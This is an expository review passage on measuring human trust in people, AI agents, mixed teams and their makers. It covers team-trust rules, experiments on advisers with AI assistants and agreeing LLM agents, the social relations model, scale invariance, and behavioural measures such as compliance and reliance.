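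## Trust in people, machines, teams and the organisations behind them

Most of the experiments on spillover involved several machines of roughly the same kind. People at work also depend on colleagues, on teams of people and machines, and on the companies that make the machines. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), an overview of research on mixed teams, counts humans, artificial agents, whole teams and institutions among the things people can trust.

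Including teams raises a second disagreement about global scores, over whether trust in a team follows from trust in its members by a fixed rule. If it does, a researcher can calculate trust in the team from separate ratings of its members. Otherwise, she has to ask about the team as well.

### From members to team

Suppose the plant operator works with a human colleague and an AI agent that diagnoses faults, and rates her trust in each at 6 out of 7. After the agent makes several bad diagnoses, her rating of it falls to 2, while her rating of the colleague stays at 6. Her trust in the team could change in several ways.

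| Rule | Team before | Team after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6 | 4 |
| Weighted average, three quarters on the colleague | 6 | 5 |
| Weakest member | 6 | 2 |
| Separate judgement | any value | any value |

If *C* is her trust in the colleague, *A* her trust in the agent and *w* the weight on the colleague, both averages have the form

$$T_{\text{team}} = wC + (1-w)A$$

and the weakest-member rule is min(*C*, *A*). A separate judgement has no such formula. Her trust in the team might stay at 6 because the colleague catches every bad diagnosis, or fall to 1 because the two of them now argue over every alarm.

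*Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023) adopts the weakest-member rule as a working hypothesis, but makes an exception for jobs that need only some members of the team. Such a job can go ahead if trust in those members is high enough, however little the others are trusted.

How far an operator should trust a team depends on how its members work together. Suppose a human colleague notices 90% of faults and an automated agent notices 60%, and their misses are independent. If either can raise the alarm, the team misses only the faults that both miss, so it catches 1 − (0.1 × 0.4) = 96%. If both must agree before anyone acts, it catches 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. Both results fall outside the range between the two members' rates, so an operator who judged the team by its average member or its weakest member would be wrong in either case, even if she judged each member perfectly.

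### When one member fails

People don't seem to follow the weakest-member rule when the team copes with the failure. In an experiment set in the video game Minecraft, 22 teams of three carried out a simulated military mission. Two operators each controlled a robotic vehicle, and the third member coordinated them. After each of six phases, the operators rated from 1 to 7 how much they could rely on their vehicle, the other operator, the coordinator and the team.

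In the third phase, one vehicle broke down and the other had to come to its aid. Operators' average rating of their own vehicle fell from 6.30 to 5.30, but their rating of the team fell only from 6.46 to 6.34. The weakest-member rule predicts a drop of about a point for the team, and a plain average of the three members they rated predicts a drop of nearly 0.4. That average is incomplete because operators didn't rate themselves or the other vehicle, which were also part of the team.

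The operators who lost the most trust in "my" vehicle were mainly those whose vehicle still worked. In 18 of the 22 teams, the other operator's vehicle had broken down. They may have resented the detour, or distrust may have spread from the broken vehicle to its twin. A drop in trust in a named source therefore doesn't prove that the source failed.

Chung et al. also asked people how much they trusted each teammate and the team as a whole, in 30 teams of two people and two software agents that moved coloured blocks to a drop zone. In some trials both agents were fully reliable, in others both were reliable half the time, and in the rest one agent was fully reliable and the other was reliable half the time. Teams that finished faster trusted the team more, and their ratings agreed more closely. Reliable agents could have caused the faster times, the higher trust and the closer agreement, so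 the association doesn't show that trust made anyone faster.

"Team trust" can also mean the trust that a team's members hold, rather than trust in the team. In that sense, it matters whether the members agree. Four operators who rate an agent 4, 4, 4 and 4 have the same average as four who rate it 7, 7, 1 and 1, but the second crew may have trouble deciding whether to act on the agent's advice. In *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush argue that researchers need to consider this spread to understand how trust affects a team's performance.

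Three papers from the 2025 annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society address the same problem. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) validates a scale and presents a model of team trust, and *From Parts to Whole* (2025) concerns how trust in AI and trust in people shape trust in the system they form. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises a difficulty for any such model, because existing questionnaires, developed either for people or for automation, may miss what is particular to mixed teams. *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* presents a search-and-rescue task in which one person works with two subteams of autonomous agents, and measures trust in individuals, subteams and the whole team.

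### An adviser with an AI assistant

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, asked the same three questions about a person, a machine and the two together. Their 157 online participants each played a student planning courses with a human adviser, in a simulation made of screenshots and messages. Some advisers worked alone, while others had an AI assistant that either checked the schedule when the adviser asked or monitored the conversation automatically.

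In half the sessions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser didn't notice at first. The AI then caught the mistake or, if there was no AI, the adviser found it by checking a rule book. Every student ended up with a valid schedule, so the groups differed only in how they reached it.

Everyone rated the adviser, and the 109 people whose adviser had an AI also rated the AI and the "advisor-AI team". Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether each was trustworthy, whether they felt good relying on it, and whether they could trust the information it presented.

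The adviser's error lowered trust in the adviser on all three questions and trust in the pair on two of them. It had no significant effect on trust in the AI. Kim and colleagues report test statistics for the pair rather than average ratings, but the size of each drop can be estimated from the test statistic *F*, the standard deviation *s* of the ratings, and the numbers of people who saw an error (53) and who did not (56):

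$$\text{drop} \approx s\sqrt{F\left(\frac{1}{53}+\frac{1}{56}\right)}$$

| Question | Drop for the adviser | Drop for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Good feeling when relying on it | 0.91 | 0.57 (not quite significant) |
| Trust the information | 0.83 | 0.65 |

The average drop in trust in the pair was about 70% of the drop in trust in the adviser. If trust in the AI didn't change, a plain average of trust in the two would give 50%, so people may have put a weight of roughly 0.7 on the adviser. That would make sense, since the adviser was the one they talked to. But the estimates for the pair are uncertain by about a quarter of a point either way, so a plain average is possible. A weakest-member rule could also produce a smaller drop for the pair if people trusted the AI less than the adviser to begin with.

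For the dispute over sources, the more useful result is that trust in the AI held steady. A single question about "the advice" would have mixed a source that lost trust with one that didn't. But in the survey by Mehta and colleagues, a pilot's error also lowered trust in the aircraft's devices. People had just seen the AI assistant work, whereas the survey's respondents had no evidence of how well the autopilot and landing gear worked.

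The AI did not gain trust by catching the mistake either, though Kim and colleagues had expected it to. They suggest that people saw the correction as a procedure rather than a judgement, and point out that participants never saw the AI fail or explain itself. If the AI had missed some errors, people might have had more evidence for judging it. Whether the adviser called on the AI or the AI monitored automatically also made no significant difference, and a Bayesian analysis moderately favoured no effect.

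Kim and colleagues conclude that people continued to hold the adviser responsible. But they inferred this from the trust ratings and didn't ask anyone who was responsible. A person can lose trust in an adviser's competence without blaming her.

Participants disagreed much more about whether they could trust the adviser's information after an error (standard deviation 1.47) than without one (0.92), evidently because some forgave her mistake and others didn't. Ratings of the AI showed no similar increase in variation.

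### When a person and a machine disagree

In 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide. Their automated warning systems told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot descended, but the second followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend as well, and the planes collided. A pilot who receives conflicting advice can't rely on a general trust in advice, because he can't follow both sources.

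*In Automation We Trust*, a 2016 paper by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, opens with this accident. They gave 126 students a similar conflict, but with nothing at stake. The students had to choose a route for a military convoy through a hostile city. An automated map recommended one route, and an intelligence officer in a video clip recommended another. After choosing, the students filled in one questionnaire about the officer and another about the map.

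Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more (a standardised coefficient of 0.23), but perceived risk did not predict trust in the map. Those who reported a heavier workload trusted the map less (−0.25). If trust were one attitude to all the advice, the same circumstances should predict trust in both sources. The workload result is shaky because the questionnaire items had low internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha 0.49). Pearson and colleagues also measured perceived risk and workload rather than varying them, so students who trusted the officer for other reasons may have been more worried about the convoy.

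The same data give some support for a general attitude. Students with a more trusting disposition trusted both the officer (0.50) and the map (0.33) more, even though the disposition questionnaire included items about people, such as "I believe in human goodness". Answering habits could explain part of this link.

The study can't show which source students trusted more, because it asked different questions about each. The officer's questionnaire had 21 questions about matters such as skill, and the map's had 11. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same questions about each source and changing only the noun.

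Trust ratings for people and machines may not be comparable, even when the questions are identical. Chung and Yang ran an experiment in which a human leader directed one human subordinate and two artificial agents in a block-moving task. According to Purdue University's *New Paper on Leaders' Trust in HAT Presented at CHI 2026* (2026), leaders gave people a baseline of trust because people can adapt, but judged agents mainly on efficiency and obedience. A leader might therefore give a person and an agent the same score for different reasons.

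Leaders' trust in their human subordinates stayed stable, while their trust in agents fell when the agents had low ability, and fell more when they had low integrity. The experimenters varied only the agents, so the human subordinates may have given leaders less reason to lose trust, and the difference doesn't show that people forgive other people more readily than machines.

Ross made the comparison more directly and found the reverse. In her search-and-rescue experiment, after a teammate made the same obvious error, participants were less likely to accept its next recommendation if they believed it was human than if they believed it was a robot. This finding concerns dependence immediately after a failure, not ratings of trust. People may see a machine's mistake as a one-off glitch and a person's as a sign of carelessness, though the opposite view would be just as easy to defend.

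### Trust at second hand

A colleague's account may give an operator a firm opinion of an aid she has never used. *TIP* (2023), a mathematical model of trust in teams with several people and several robots, therefore separates a person's direct experience of a robot from indirect experience through a teammate.

One simple way to picture the indirect part is as a step towards the colleague's opinion, with a longer step the more she trusts the colleague:

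$$\Delta T = k \times P \times (T_{\text{colleague}} - T_{\text{own}})$$

*P* is her trust in the colleague, from 0 to 1, and *k* is how readily opinions pass between them. Suppose she trusts the flow aid at 50 out of 100, her colleague trusts it at 90, and *k* is 0.5. Her trust in the aid then rises by 16 points if *P* is 0.8, but by only 8 if *P* is 0.4.

On this view, friends should influence each other more than strangers do. To test this, an experiment with 64 people had pairs of friends and pairs of strangers complete 15 sessions of a threat-detection task with two drones of differing reliability. Participants rated their trust in drones they had experienced directly and in those they had experienced only indirectly. In both kinds of pair, one partner's trust in a drone influenced the other's. Friends trusted their partners much more than strangers did, but the size of this influence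 did not differ significantly between friends and strangers.

With about 16 pairs of each kind, assuming the groups were equal in size, the study could have missed a moderate difference. If the result holds up, trusting someone as a friend differs from trusting her as a judge of drones, and only the second should appear in the formula as *P*. This applies Lee and See's point about goals to a person. It also means that a rating can be specific to one source and still rest on someone else's experience of that source.

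### Agents that agree with each other

Separate trust ratings also leave out whether the sources are independent of each other. Suppose three AI agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and all three give the same answer. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 98\%$$

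If two agents are each right 80% of the time, but run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, an answer they agree on is still only 80% likely to be right. A user could judge each agent's accuracy perfectly and still badly misjudge how likely the agents are to be right when they agree.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, studied how agreement among AI agents affects people's opinions. Each of 127 participants from Britain and the United States discussed two topics, one factual and one about values, in a group chat with three agents based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, at the start and around each of four rounds of chat.

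All three agents disagreed with one group of participants throughout. With a second group, one agent disagreed and two agreed. With the third group, one agent disagreed from the start, another began to disagree in the third round, and the last did so in the fourth.

On factual topics, people who faced three opponents changed their opinions fastest and furthest. Their opinions moved between 0.68 and 1.06 standard deviations further, depending on the round, than those of people whose agents changed sides gradually. Midway through, they were also more confident than people with a single dissenter. By the end, people whose agents had changed sides gradually were also more confident than those with a single dissenter, by 0.77 standard deviations. Changes on questions of value were smaller and less consistent.

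Lee and Lee attribute these effects to people treating agreement among the agents as a signal, independent of what the agents wrote. The design makes that hard to establish, because three opponents can present more counterarguments than one, and the people with a single dissenter also had two agents arguing on their side. To isolate the effect of agreement, an experimenter would have to show everyone the same arguments and vary only how many agents appeared to hold them.

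Participants' written comments are better evidence of whom they trusted. Some dismissed agents that supported them as "yes-men" and thought the dissenter was more independent. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and kept their original view. Some grew more confident as the agents converged, while others became suspicious because the agents gave no reason for switching. These people were judging the relations between sources as well as each source. They had little evidence for these judgements, and Lee and Lee propose that interfaces show whether agents share tools, memory or sources of information.

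A question about the whole group could reveal suspicions of this kind, which three separate ratings might miss. It would need to be specific, such as whether the agents reached their views independently, because "How much do you trust the agents?" would only produce another average.

### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some philosophers think all these questionnaires ask about trust in the wrong thing. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but can't properly trust it, and that trust belongs with the people and organisations behind it. Ryan criticises 2019 guidelines in which the European Commission's expert group on AI called for trustworthiness in both the technology and its makers.

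Ryan compares three accounts of trust. In all of them, the person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes it is competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it doesn't. The rational account adds nothing to these conditions and treats trust as a prediction. The affective account adds that the other party acts out of goodwill. The normative account adds instead that the other party acts on a commitment, so the person expects it to do what it ought to do. In the affective and normative accounts, someone whose trust is broken may feel betrayed rather than just disappointed.

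AI can satisfy the first three conditions. The plant operator may be confident in the temperature aid, think it competent and be at risk if it fails. But the aid has no goodwill towards her and can't answer for its conduct. Ryan concludes that only the rational account fits AI, and that this account describes reliance, since motives play no part in it. He also warns that people who call a machine trustworthy may blame the machine when it fails and overlook the company that built it or the managers who installed it.

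Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher, grants that artefacts don't meet the strict criteria for trust, but holds that people may still have "quasi trust" in them when they appear as something like social partners. Quasi trust depends on how the machine appears to the person, not on what it can do. Ryan replies that quasi trust is just misplaced trust.

For measurement, much of this disagreement is about the word "trust". Lee and See's definition doesn't require the possibility of betrayal, and the attitude they describe varies between people and can be measured, whatever it is called. Even misplaced trust has effects, and a designer who wants to correct it needs to know how much there is.

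Ryan's argument is stronger against particular questions. On his view, it makes sense to ask whether a machine is reliable, but not whether it is honest or well-intentioned, unless the question is indirectly about its developers. Yet people do answer such questions, and the leaders in Chung and Yang's experiment reacted more strongly to low integrity in agents than to low ability. Ryan could take this as evidence of the confusion he warns about. The leaders' reaction could also be reasonable, because an agent that doesn't do as it is told is hard to plan around, whatever its motives.

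Tielman and colleagues describe "contractual trust", which connects trust in a system with trust in its developer. It is the belief that the trusted party will keep to particular commitments, such as a stated standard of accuracy or privacy. When that party is an AI system, the contract implies an obligation on its developer. The operator can then ask whether the aid will meet the standard and whether the company will put things right if it doesn't.

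Researchers have mostly asked about trust in the AI system that makes the predictions, and *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (2024) objects to this limit. Many products built on large language models (LLMs) come from a chain of companies, in which one trains the model, another builds an application on it and a third sells it to customers. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute likewise argues that people's attitudes to the organisations and individuals around a system play a crucial and often neglected part in their trust. In interviews with seven AI practitioners and seven people affected by AI-assisted decisions, other people influenced trust more strongly than the system's own features did. Fourteen interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that a rating of trust in "the AI" may include a good deal of trust in other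 people.

A questionnaire could measure trust in each source by asking each person the same short questions about the aid, the company that makes it and the regulator that approved it, as Kim and colleagues did for the adviser, the AI and the pair. The answers should diverge after some events and not others. If a cracked sensor disables the temperature aid, the operator has reason to distrust that aid but little reason to distrust its maker. If she learns that the company concealed failed tests, she has reason to distrust both, because she had been relying on the company to tell her about faults she can't check for herself. The dishonest phone-plan assistant in McGrath and colleagues' story is an example of the second case.

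## How much of a trust score belongs to the person, the machine and the pairing

When people answer the same questions about several sources, each score combines the person's general readiness to trust, the source's general reputation, and dyadic trust, which is specific to that person and source. The size of each part matters to the dispute over global scores, because a single score is adequate if people differ mainly in how trusting they are, but not if they differ mainly in which sources they trust.

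### Splitting a rating into its parts

Person *i*'s rating of source *j* on occasion *t* can be written as

$$X_{ijt} = \mu + a_i + b_j + g_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here *μ* is the grand mean, the average of all the ratings. The person effect *a* is how far this person's average rating of all the sources lies above or below the grand mean. The source effect *b* is how far this source's average rating from all the people lies above or below the grand mean. The pairing effect *g* is whatever lasting trust or distrust this person has in this source beyond those two effects. The error *e* is anything that changes from one rating to the next, such as a passing mood or a careless mark.

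The approach comes from research on how people see one another. The psychologist David Kenny and his colleague Larry La Voie developed it in the late 1970s as the social relations model. Kenny (2021) calls the three effects perceiver, target and relationship.

In this invented example, three users rate their trust in three AI agents from 0 to 100.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | User's average |
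|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 85 | 55 | 40 | 60 |
| User 2 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| User 3 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 40 |
| Agent's average | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

The grand mean is 50, so the user effects are +10, 0 and −10, and the agent effects are +20, 0 and −20. From these alone, User 1 should rate Agent A at 50 + 10 + 20 = 80. She gives it 85, which leaves 5 points that neither her general trust nor the agent's reputation explains. If there is no error, these 5 points are the pairing effect.

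| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| User 2 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| User 3 | 0 | +5 | −5 |

The squared distances of the ratings from 50 add up to 3,150. The agents account for 2,400 of this (76%), the users for 600 (19%) and the pairings for 150 (5%).

If each user answered a question about overall trust by averaging their trust in the three agents, the answers would be 60, 50 and 40. Averaging cancels the agent effects, so these answers contain only the grand mean and the user effects. A manager could see from them that User 3 is the most wary, but not that everyone trusts Agent C least.

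Averages become harder to interpret when people work with different sources. If User 3 had never used Agent C, his average would be 52.5, and he would look more trusting than User 2.

The shares also depend on which sources the researcher chooses, so no single percentage can describe how dyadic trust is in general. If the three agents had been equally good, and the users and pairing effects had stayed the same, the users would account for 80% of the variation and the pairings for 20%. Studies of nearly identical gauges will therefore tend to find large person effects, while studies that compare an excellent robot with a terrible one will tend to find a large source effect.

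### Why one rating per pair is not enough

With one rating per pair, User 1's extra 5 points for Agent A could be a lasting preference or an accidental click. Suppose the users rate the agents again a week later, and the agents are working just as well. User 1 gives 80, 55 and 45, User 2 gives 65, 55 and 30, and User 3 gives 65, 40 and 15. All the averages are unchanged, but some of the leftover points are different. Each cell below shows the first week's leftover, then the second week's.

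| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | +5, 0 | −5, −5 | 0, +5 |
| User 2 | −5, −5 | 0, +5 | +5, 0 |
| User 3 | 0, +5 | +5, 0 | −5, −5 |

Multiplying the two numbers in each cell and adding the products gives 75. The sum would have been 150 if every leftover had recurred, and close to zero if they had all been chance. About half of the leftover variation therefore reflects the pairings, so dyadic trust accounts for between 2% and 3% of all the variation, rather than 5%. (Nine pairs are far too few for a real estimate.)

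People who rate their trust again after a minute may remember their first answer, which makes a careless mark look like a lasting attitude. After a long gap, their trust may have changed. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 15 first-time users of adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. A researcher who compared only the first two drives would have mistaken some of this learning for measurement error.

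A researcher can also ask several similar questions in one sitting and treat them as repeated measurements. This helps separate the effect of the pairing from careless answers, but not from a mood that affects every answer about one source.

The ratings can come from either of two designs. In a "round robin", everyone in a group rates everyone else. In a "block" design, the members of one subgroup rate those of another. The block design suits operators and their aids, although only the operators fill in questionnaires. Kenny writes that researchers can't use the social relations model if each person belongs to just one pair. That rules out using it for studies like those by McGrath and colleagues.

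If the participants come from several crews, the model also needs a group effect. *The Effects of Partner Extraversion and Agreeableness on Trust* used one for small groups of people. Without it, a bad week that lowered one crew's trust in everything would look like unusual wariness in its individual members.

Some spillover experiments come close to the right design. In the smart-home experiment by Lopez et al., for example, each student rated four rooms more than once, though a reanalysis would have to account for the failures in the living room.

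### Shares for people and hints for machines

No published figures seem to split the variation in trust in automation, robots or AI advisers into parts due to the person, the source, the pairing and error. The best available figures concern how people judge other people.

In a summary of that research, Kenny (2021) reports that the relationship effect accounts for 42% of the variance in personality ratings and 57% in liking. It also accounted for 57% of the variance in how satisfied 874 business students were with their co-workers after ten weeks in teams. If trust in machines were similar, the pairing would matter more than either the person or the machine.

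The pairing may account for less of a trust score when people rate machines than when they rate each other, because a colleague may be friendly to one person and cold to another, whereas a simple alarm treats every operator alike. But people can form individual views even of something that treats them all the same. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* describes two studies in which 993 people judged 156 voices. Listeners' individual preferences mattered as much as their shared views for traits such as trustworthiness, and shared views mattered more only for more obvious characteristics, such as age and gender. Hehman and colleagues (2017) analysed about 700,000 ratings of faces and likewise found that the combination of perceiver and face explained a substantial part of the variance.

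Those were first impressions, which may not last. In three studies that Kenny summarises, relationship effects before two people had met had an average correlation of only 0.27 with those after about ten minutes together. Among people who met for an hour on four consecutive days, relationship effects correlated at 0.76 from one day to the next, and target effects at 0.98. A person's particular liking for a robot in a short demonstration may therefore be a poor predictor of her later trust in it.

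*Diagnosing the locus of trust* (2016) studied how these shares change over time for three facets of trust between people: perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. At first, the truster had the most influence on all three. That influence then shrank, while the influence of the trusted person and the pairing grew. Eventually the trusted person mattered most for ability and integrity, but the truster still mattered most for benevolence.

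This agrees with Lee and See's view that propensity to trust matters less as people gain experience. Differences between people probably matter most at the start, so short experiments, like most of those on spillover, may favour global scores.

The most closely related large study of AI found that differences between people mattered most. In *Trust and Acceptance Challenges in the Adoption of AI Applications*, Kauttonen, Rousi and Alamäki (2025) surveyed 1,100 Finns, each of whom rated five of eight uses of AI in health care, ranging from activity monitoring to robotic surgery. The researchers trained a model to predict trust and acceptance from 33 characteristics of each person. Attitudes to technology, use of technology and personality were the main influences, and the use of AI being rated mattered less than the researchers had expected.

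This supports a global score for public opinion about AI in health care. But participants judged descriptions rather than systems they had used, which probably gave their general attitudes more weight. Influence in a predictive model also differs from a share of variance. The survey asked 21 questions about each use, so a reanalysis could treat the trust questions as repeated measurements and estimate the pairing effects.

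*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) reports shares of variance for ratings of messages written by a language model, but not for trust. Stable differences between participants accounted for 61% of the variance in how effective the messages seemed, but 23% in how empathetic they seemed. The other 39% for effectiveness includes differences between messages, pairing effects and error, so it can't be attributed to the messages alone. The contrast suggests that a single overall trust score could miss little of the variation in one facet of trust and much of it in another.

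Some apparent pairing effects are attitudes to a whole class of sources. In *Propensity to trust shapes perceptions of comforting touch*, 152 people rated the trustworthiness of humans and a robot. Those more inclined to trust people gave the humans higher ratings, and those more inclined to trust technology gave the robot higher ratings. If a study included only one human and one robot, a general suspicion of robots would look like distrust of that particular robot. To separate the two, a researcher would need several humans and several robots, and a term in the statistical model for each rater's attitude to each class.

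People may also differ in how sharply they distinguish sources. The original social relations model assumes that the effects vary equally for everyone. Kenny, Goldring and Jung (2022), in *The Extended Social Relations Model*, drop that assumption and measure "dissimilation", the tendency to see targets differently. In the invented example, User 2's ratings span 30 points and the other users' span 45. If that difference lasted, a global question would lose less information about User 2. Some people may therefore hold one attitude and others several, just as some show assimilation and others contrast.

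### Comparing people and following them over time

Trust in two sources can be positively related across people but negatively related within each person over time. In an invented example, three operators rate two aids from 1 to 7 before and after one of them, the temperature aid, fails.

| | Temperature aid | Flow aid |
|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 4 → 2 | 3 → 5 |
| Operator 2 | 5 → 3 | 4 → 6 |
| Operator 3 | 6 → 4 | 5 → 7 |

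Operators with higher average trust in one aid also have higher average trust in the other, with a correlation of +1. But each operator's trust in the flow aid rises as her trust in the temperature aid falls, so the correlation between changes within a person is −1. Pooling all six pairs of ratings gives a correlation of −0.2, which describes neither pattern. A defender of global scores could correctly cite the first correlation as evidence of a general attitude, and a critic could correctly cite the second as evidence of contrast.

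A multilevel analysis separates differences between people from changes within a person by splitting each rating into the person's average and the deviation from it on that occasion. Researchers can then examine how questions group together at each level. The groupings may differ because ratings vary for different reasons at each level. Upbringing, personality and answering habits can make one person's ratings higher than another's, but they can't explain why a person's ratings fell on a particular day.

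Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, used this method to compare Jian's 12-item scale with one by Chancey and colleagues. The second scale matches items from Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire to Lee and See's three kinds of supporting information. Its reliability items measure performance, its understandability items measure process, and its faith items measure purpose.

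The data came from 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments. Each student took part in only one experiment but rated trust more than once. All the students used the same kind of automated alert, which was usually but not always right. Yamani and colleagues tested one structure at both levels, with an overall factor for each questionnaire. The overall factor for Chancey's questionnaire covered performance, process and purpose, and the one for Jian's covered trust and distrust.

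The questions grouped as expected, but the two overall factors were only weakly correlated. Jian's trust factor predicted all three of Chancey's factors, with small to medium effects, but Jian's distrust factor predicted none of them. Yamani and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires probably measure different constructs and that combining Jian's trust and distrust items into one score may be inappropriate.

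The questionnaires also led to different conclusions in some of the original experiments. In one, students gave higher trust ratings on Jian's scale when they did three tasks at once than when they did two, but their ratings on Chancey's scale were about the same. In another, task load affected trust on Chancey's scale but not on Jian's.

Every student rated one alert, so these two constructs are not trust in two sources. Each student's scores changed between trials, so those changes don't reveal a pairing effect either. Because Yamani and colleagues specified the same structure at both levels, their analysis doesn't establish that the structures differ. It does show that two scores with the same name can differ for the same machine. If one study measures trust in a robot with Jian's scale and another measures trust in an alarm with Chancey's, the difference between their scores may come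 from the questionnaires.

### Whether a scale works alike for each source

Using one questionnaire for every source doesn't fully solve this problem, because a question may work differently for a person and a machine. The answer *x* to question *k* about source *s* can be written as

$$x_{ks} = c_{ks} + l_{ks}T_s + e_{ks}$$

where *T* is trust in the source, *c* is the question's starting level and *l* is how far the answer moves when trust changes by one point. Before comparing average scores for two sources, a researcher needs evidence that *c* and *l* are the same for both.

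Suppose the plant operator trusts a human colleague and an AI agent equally. She gives the colleague 6 out of 7 each for reliability, competence and caring about her goals. She gives the agent 6, 6 and 3, because she doesn't think software can care about anything. The colleague's average is 6 and the agent's is 5. The social relations model would count this one-point difference as a source effect, even though she trusts them equally. If operators disagreed about whether software can care, the model would count some of the difference as a pairing effect instead.

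A difference in *l* distorts changes in trust. If answers about the agent change by only half a point for each point of trust, a fall in trust from 6 to 4 will look like a fall of one point. The agent will seem to have kept more of the operator's trust than it did, and any spillover ratio that includes the measured fall will be wrong.

*Mortal vs. Machine* presents a scale for comparing trust in humans and robots that leaves out questions unsuited to either. It covers only ability and "value congruence", which is whether the other party sets priorities and makes trade-offs as the respondent would. It excludes benevolence because current robots can't show genuine goodwill and existing questions about it led to high dropout. This makes the scores easier to compare, but it removes a facet on which trust in people and trust in robots may differ most.

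Tests of whether trust scales work the same way across tasks and countries have given mixed results. *Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks* found that one recent scale worked the same way in two tasks. Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas (2025), in *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale*, asked 586 people in five countries about facial recognition and found that some questions worked poorly in particular countries. They removed one question about the need to be cautious, which was weakest in Mongolia and Malaysia, and another about whether the system had all the functions people would expect, which was weakest in Singapore and Estonia.

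Those five samples all judged the same technology, so the study compares groups of people rather than sources. To compare an operator's trust in her colleague, an agent and the agent's manufacturer, a researcher needs to run the same kind of test across those three sources.

### The machine's side of the pair

The social relations model also covers what each member of a pair thinks of the other. Kenny calls it dyadic reciprocity when John and James especially like each other. Given enough other ratings, a researcher who questions only John can estimate his particular liking for James, but can't find out whether James returns it.

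A simple alarm cannot return a person's trust, but some AI agents adjust their behaviour to the people they work with. Tielman and colleagues point out that artificial agents can use computational models of trust to assess how reliable other agents are, and that researchers know little about how trust works in teams where humans and AI agents both make such assessments.

Suppose an agent in the plant records how often each operator overrides it and consults the frequent overriders less. One operator notices that it has stopped asking her opinion, and she comes to trust it less. Her questionnaire would show a negative pairing effect, and a researcher with no other data might look for the cause in her personality or her memory of an old failure. With the agent's logs, the researcher could see that it had been treating her differently from her colleagues.

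A machine may also work better for some people than for others without adapting to anyone. If a voice-controlled aid often mishears one operator because of her accent, her low trust in it is well calibrated, even though the same level of trust would be too low for her colleagues. To judge whether dyadic trust is well calibrated, researchers therefore need to measure how capable the source is with that person, not just on average.

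Research on people suggests a way to measure both sides of a pairing without two questionnaires. Kenny describes a study of 26 groups of strangers who talked in pairs for five minutes while observers rated how much each person mimicked the other. The pairing accounted for 55% of the variance in mimicry, and partners' mimicry of each other was strongly correlated (0.75). People liked a partner more when that partner mimicked them, but mimicking a partner didn't change how much the mimic liked that partner. A researcher could similarly record how often an AI agent consults each operator, accepts her corrections or hands a decision to her, and then test whether those actions predict her trust in the agent.

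## What behaviour and bodily signals show about trust in a particular source

A log can record what the operator does with each of her aids and how an agent treats her. If she acts on the pressure aid's alarms and ignores the temperature aid's, a researcher can see the difference without asking her. Behaviour often shows which source a person used but is much less informative about why. Kohn and colleagues call this an inverse problem because the researcher has to work back from an action to its cause.

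### What ties an action to one aid

Kohn and colleagues warn that workload and risk, as well as trust, affect how people behave towards automation. When someone has several aids, their behaviour towards one can also be affected by the others.

| Behaviour | What ties it to one source | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance (acting on an alarm) | Which aid sounded | No time to investigate, or a fault too dangerous to ignore |
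| Reliance (not checking during silence) | Which reading she leaves alone | Being busy, or another aid that covers the same fault |
| Delegation (handing over a task) | Which aid receives the task | Low confidence in doing it by hand, or no better aid on offer |
| Checking | Which reading she looks up | Checks that cost little, boredom, or trouble elsewhere on the panel |
| Response time | Which alarm or fault starts the clock | Being busy with another aid |
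| Changing an answer after advice | Whose advice came in between | Doubt about her first answer, or similar advice from another aid |

Compliance is easy to assign to a source. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures it as the share of an aid's alarms on which the screener rejected the bag. Reliance is the share of the aid's all-clears on which the screener passed the bag. With several aids, a researcher can calculate both shares for each aid *s*:

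$$\text{compliance}_s = \frac{\text{alarms from } s \text{ acted on}}{\text{alarms from } s} \qquad \text{reliance}_s = \frac{\text{silences of } s \text{ accepted}}{\text{silences of } s}$$

When all three aids are silent and the operator does nothing, it is harder to tell which aid she is relying on. Her inaction counts as reliance on each of them, although she may be relying on only one.

Even with a single aid, compliance can be higher when reliance is lower. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. The researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, and both lowered trust by similar amounts. But people complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the aid prone to false alarms.

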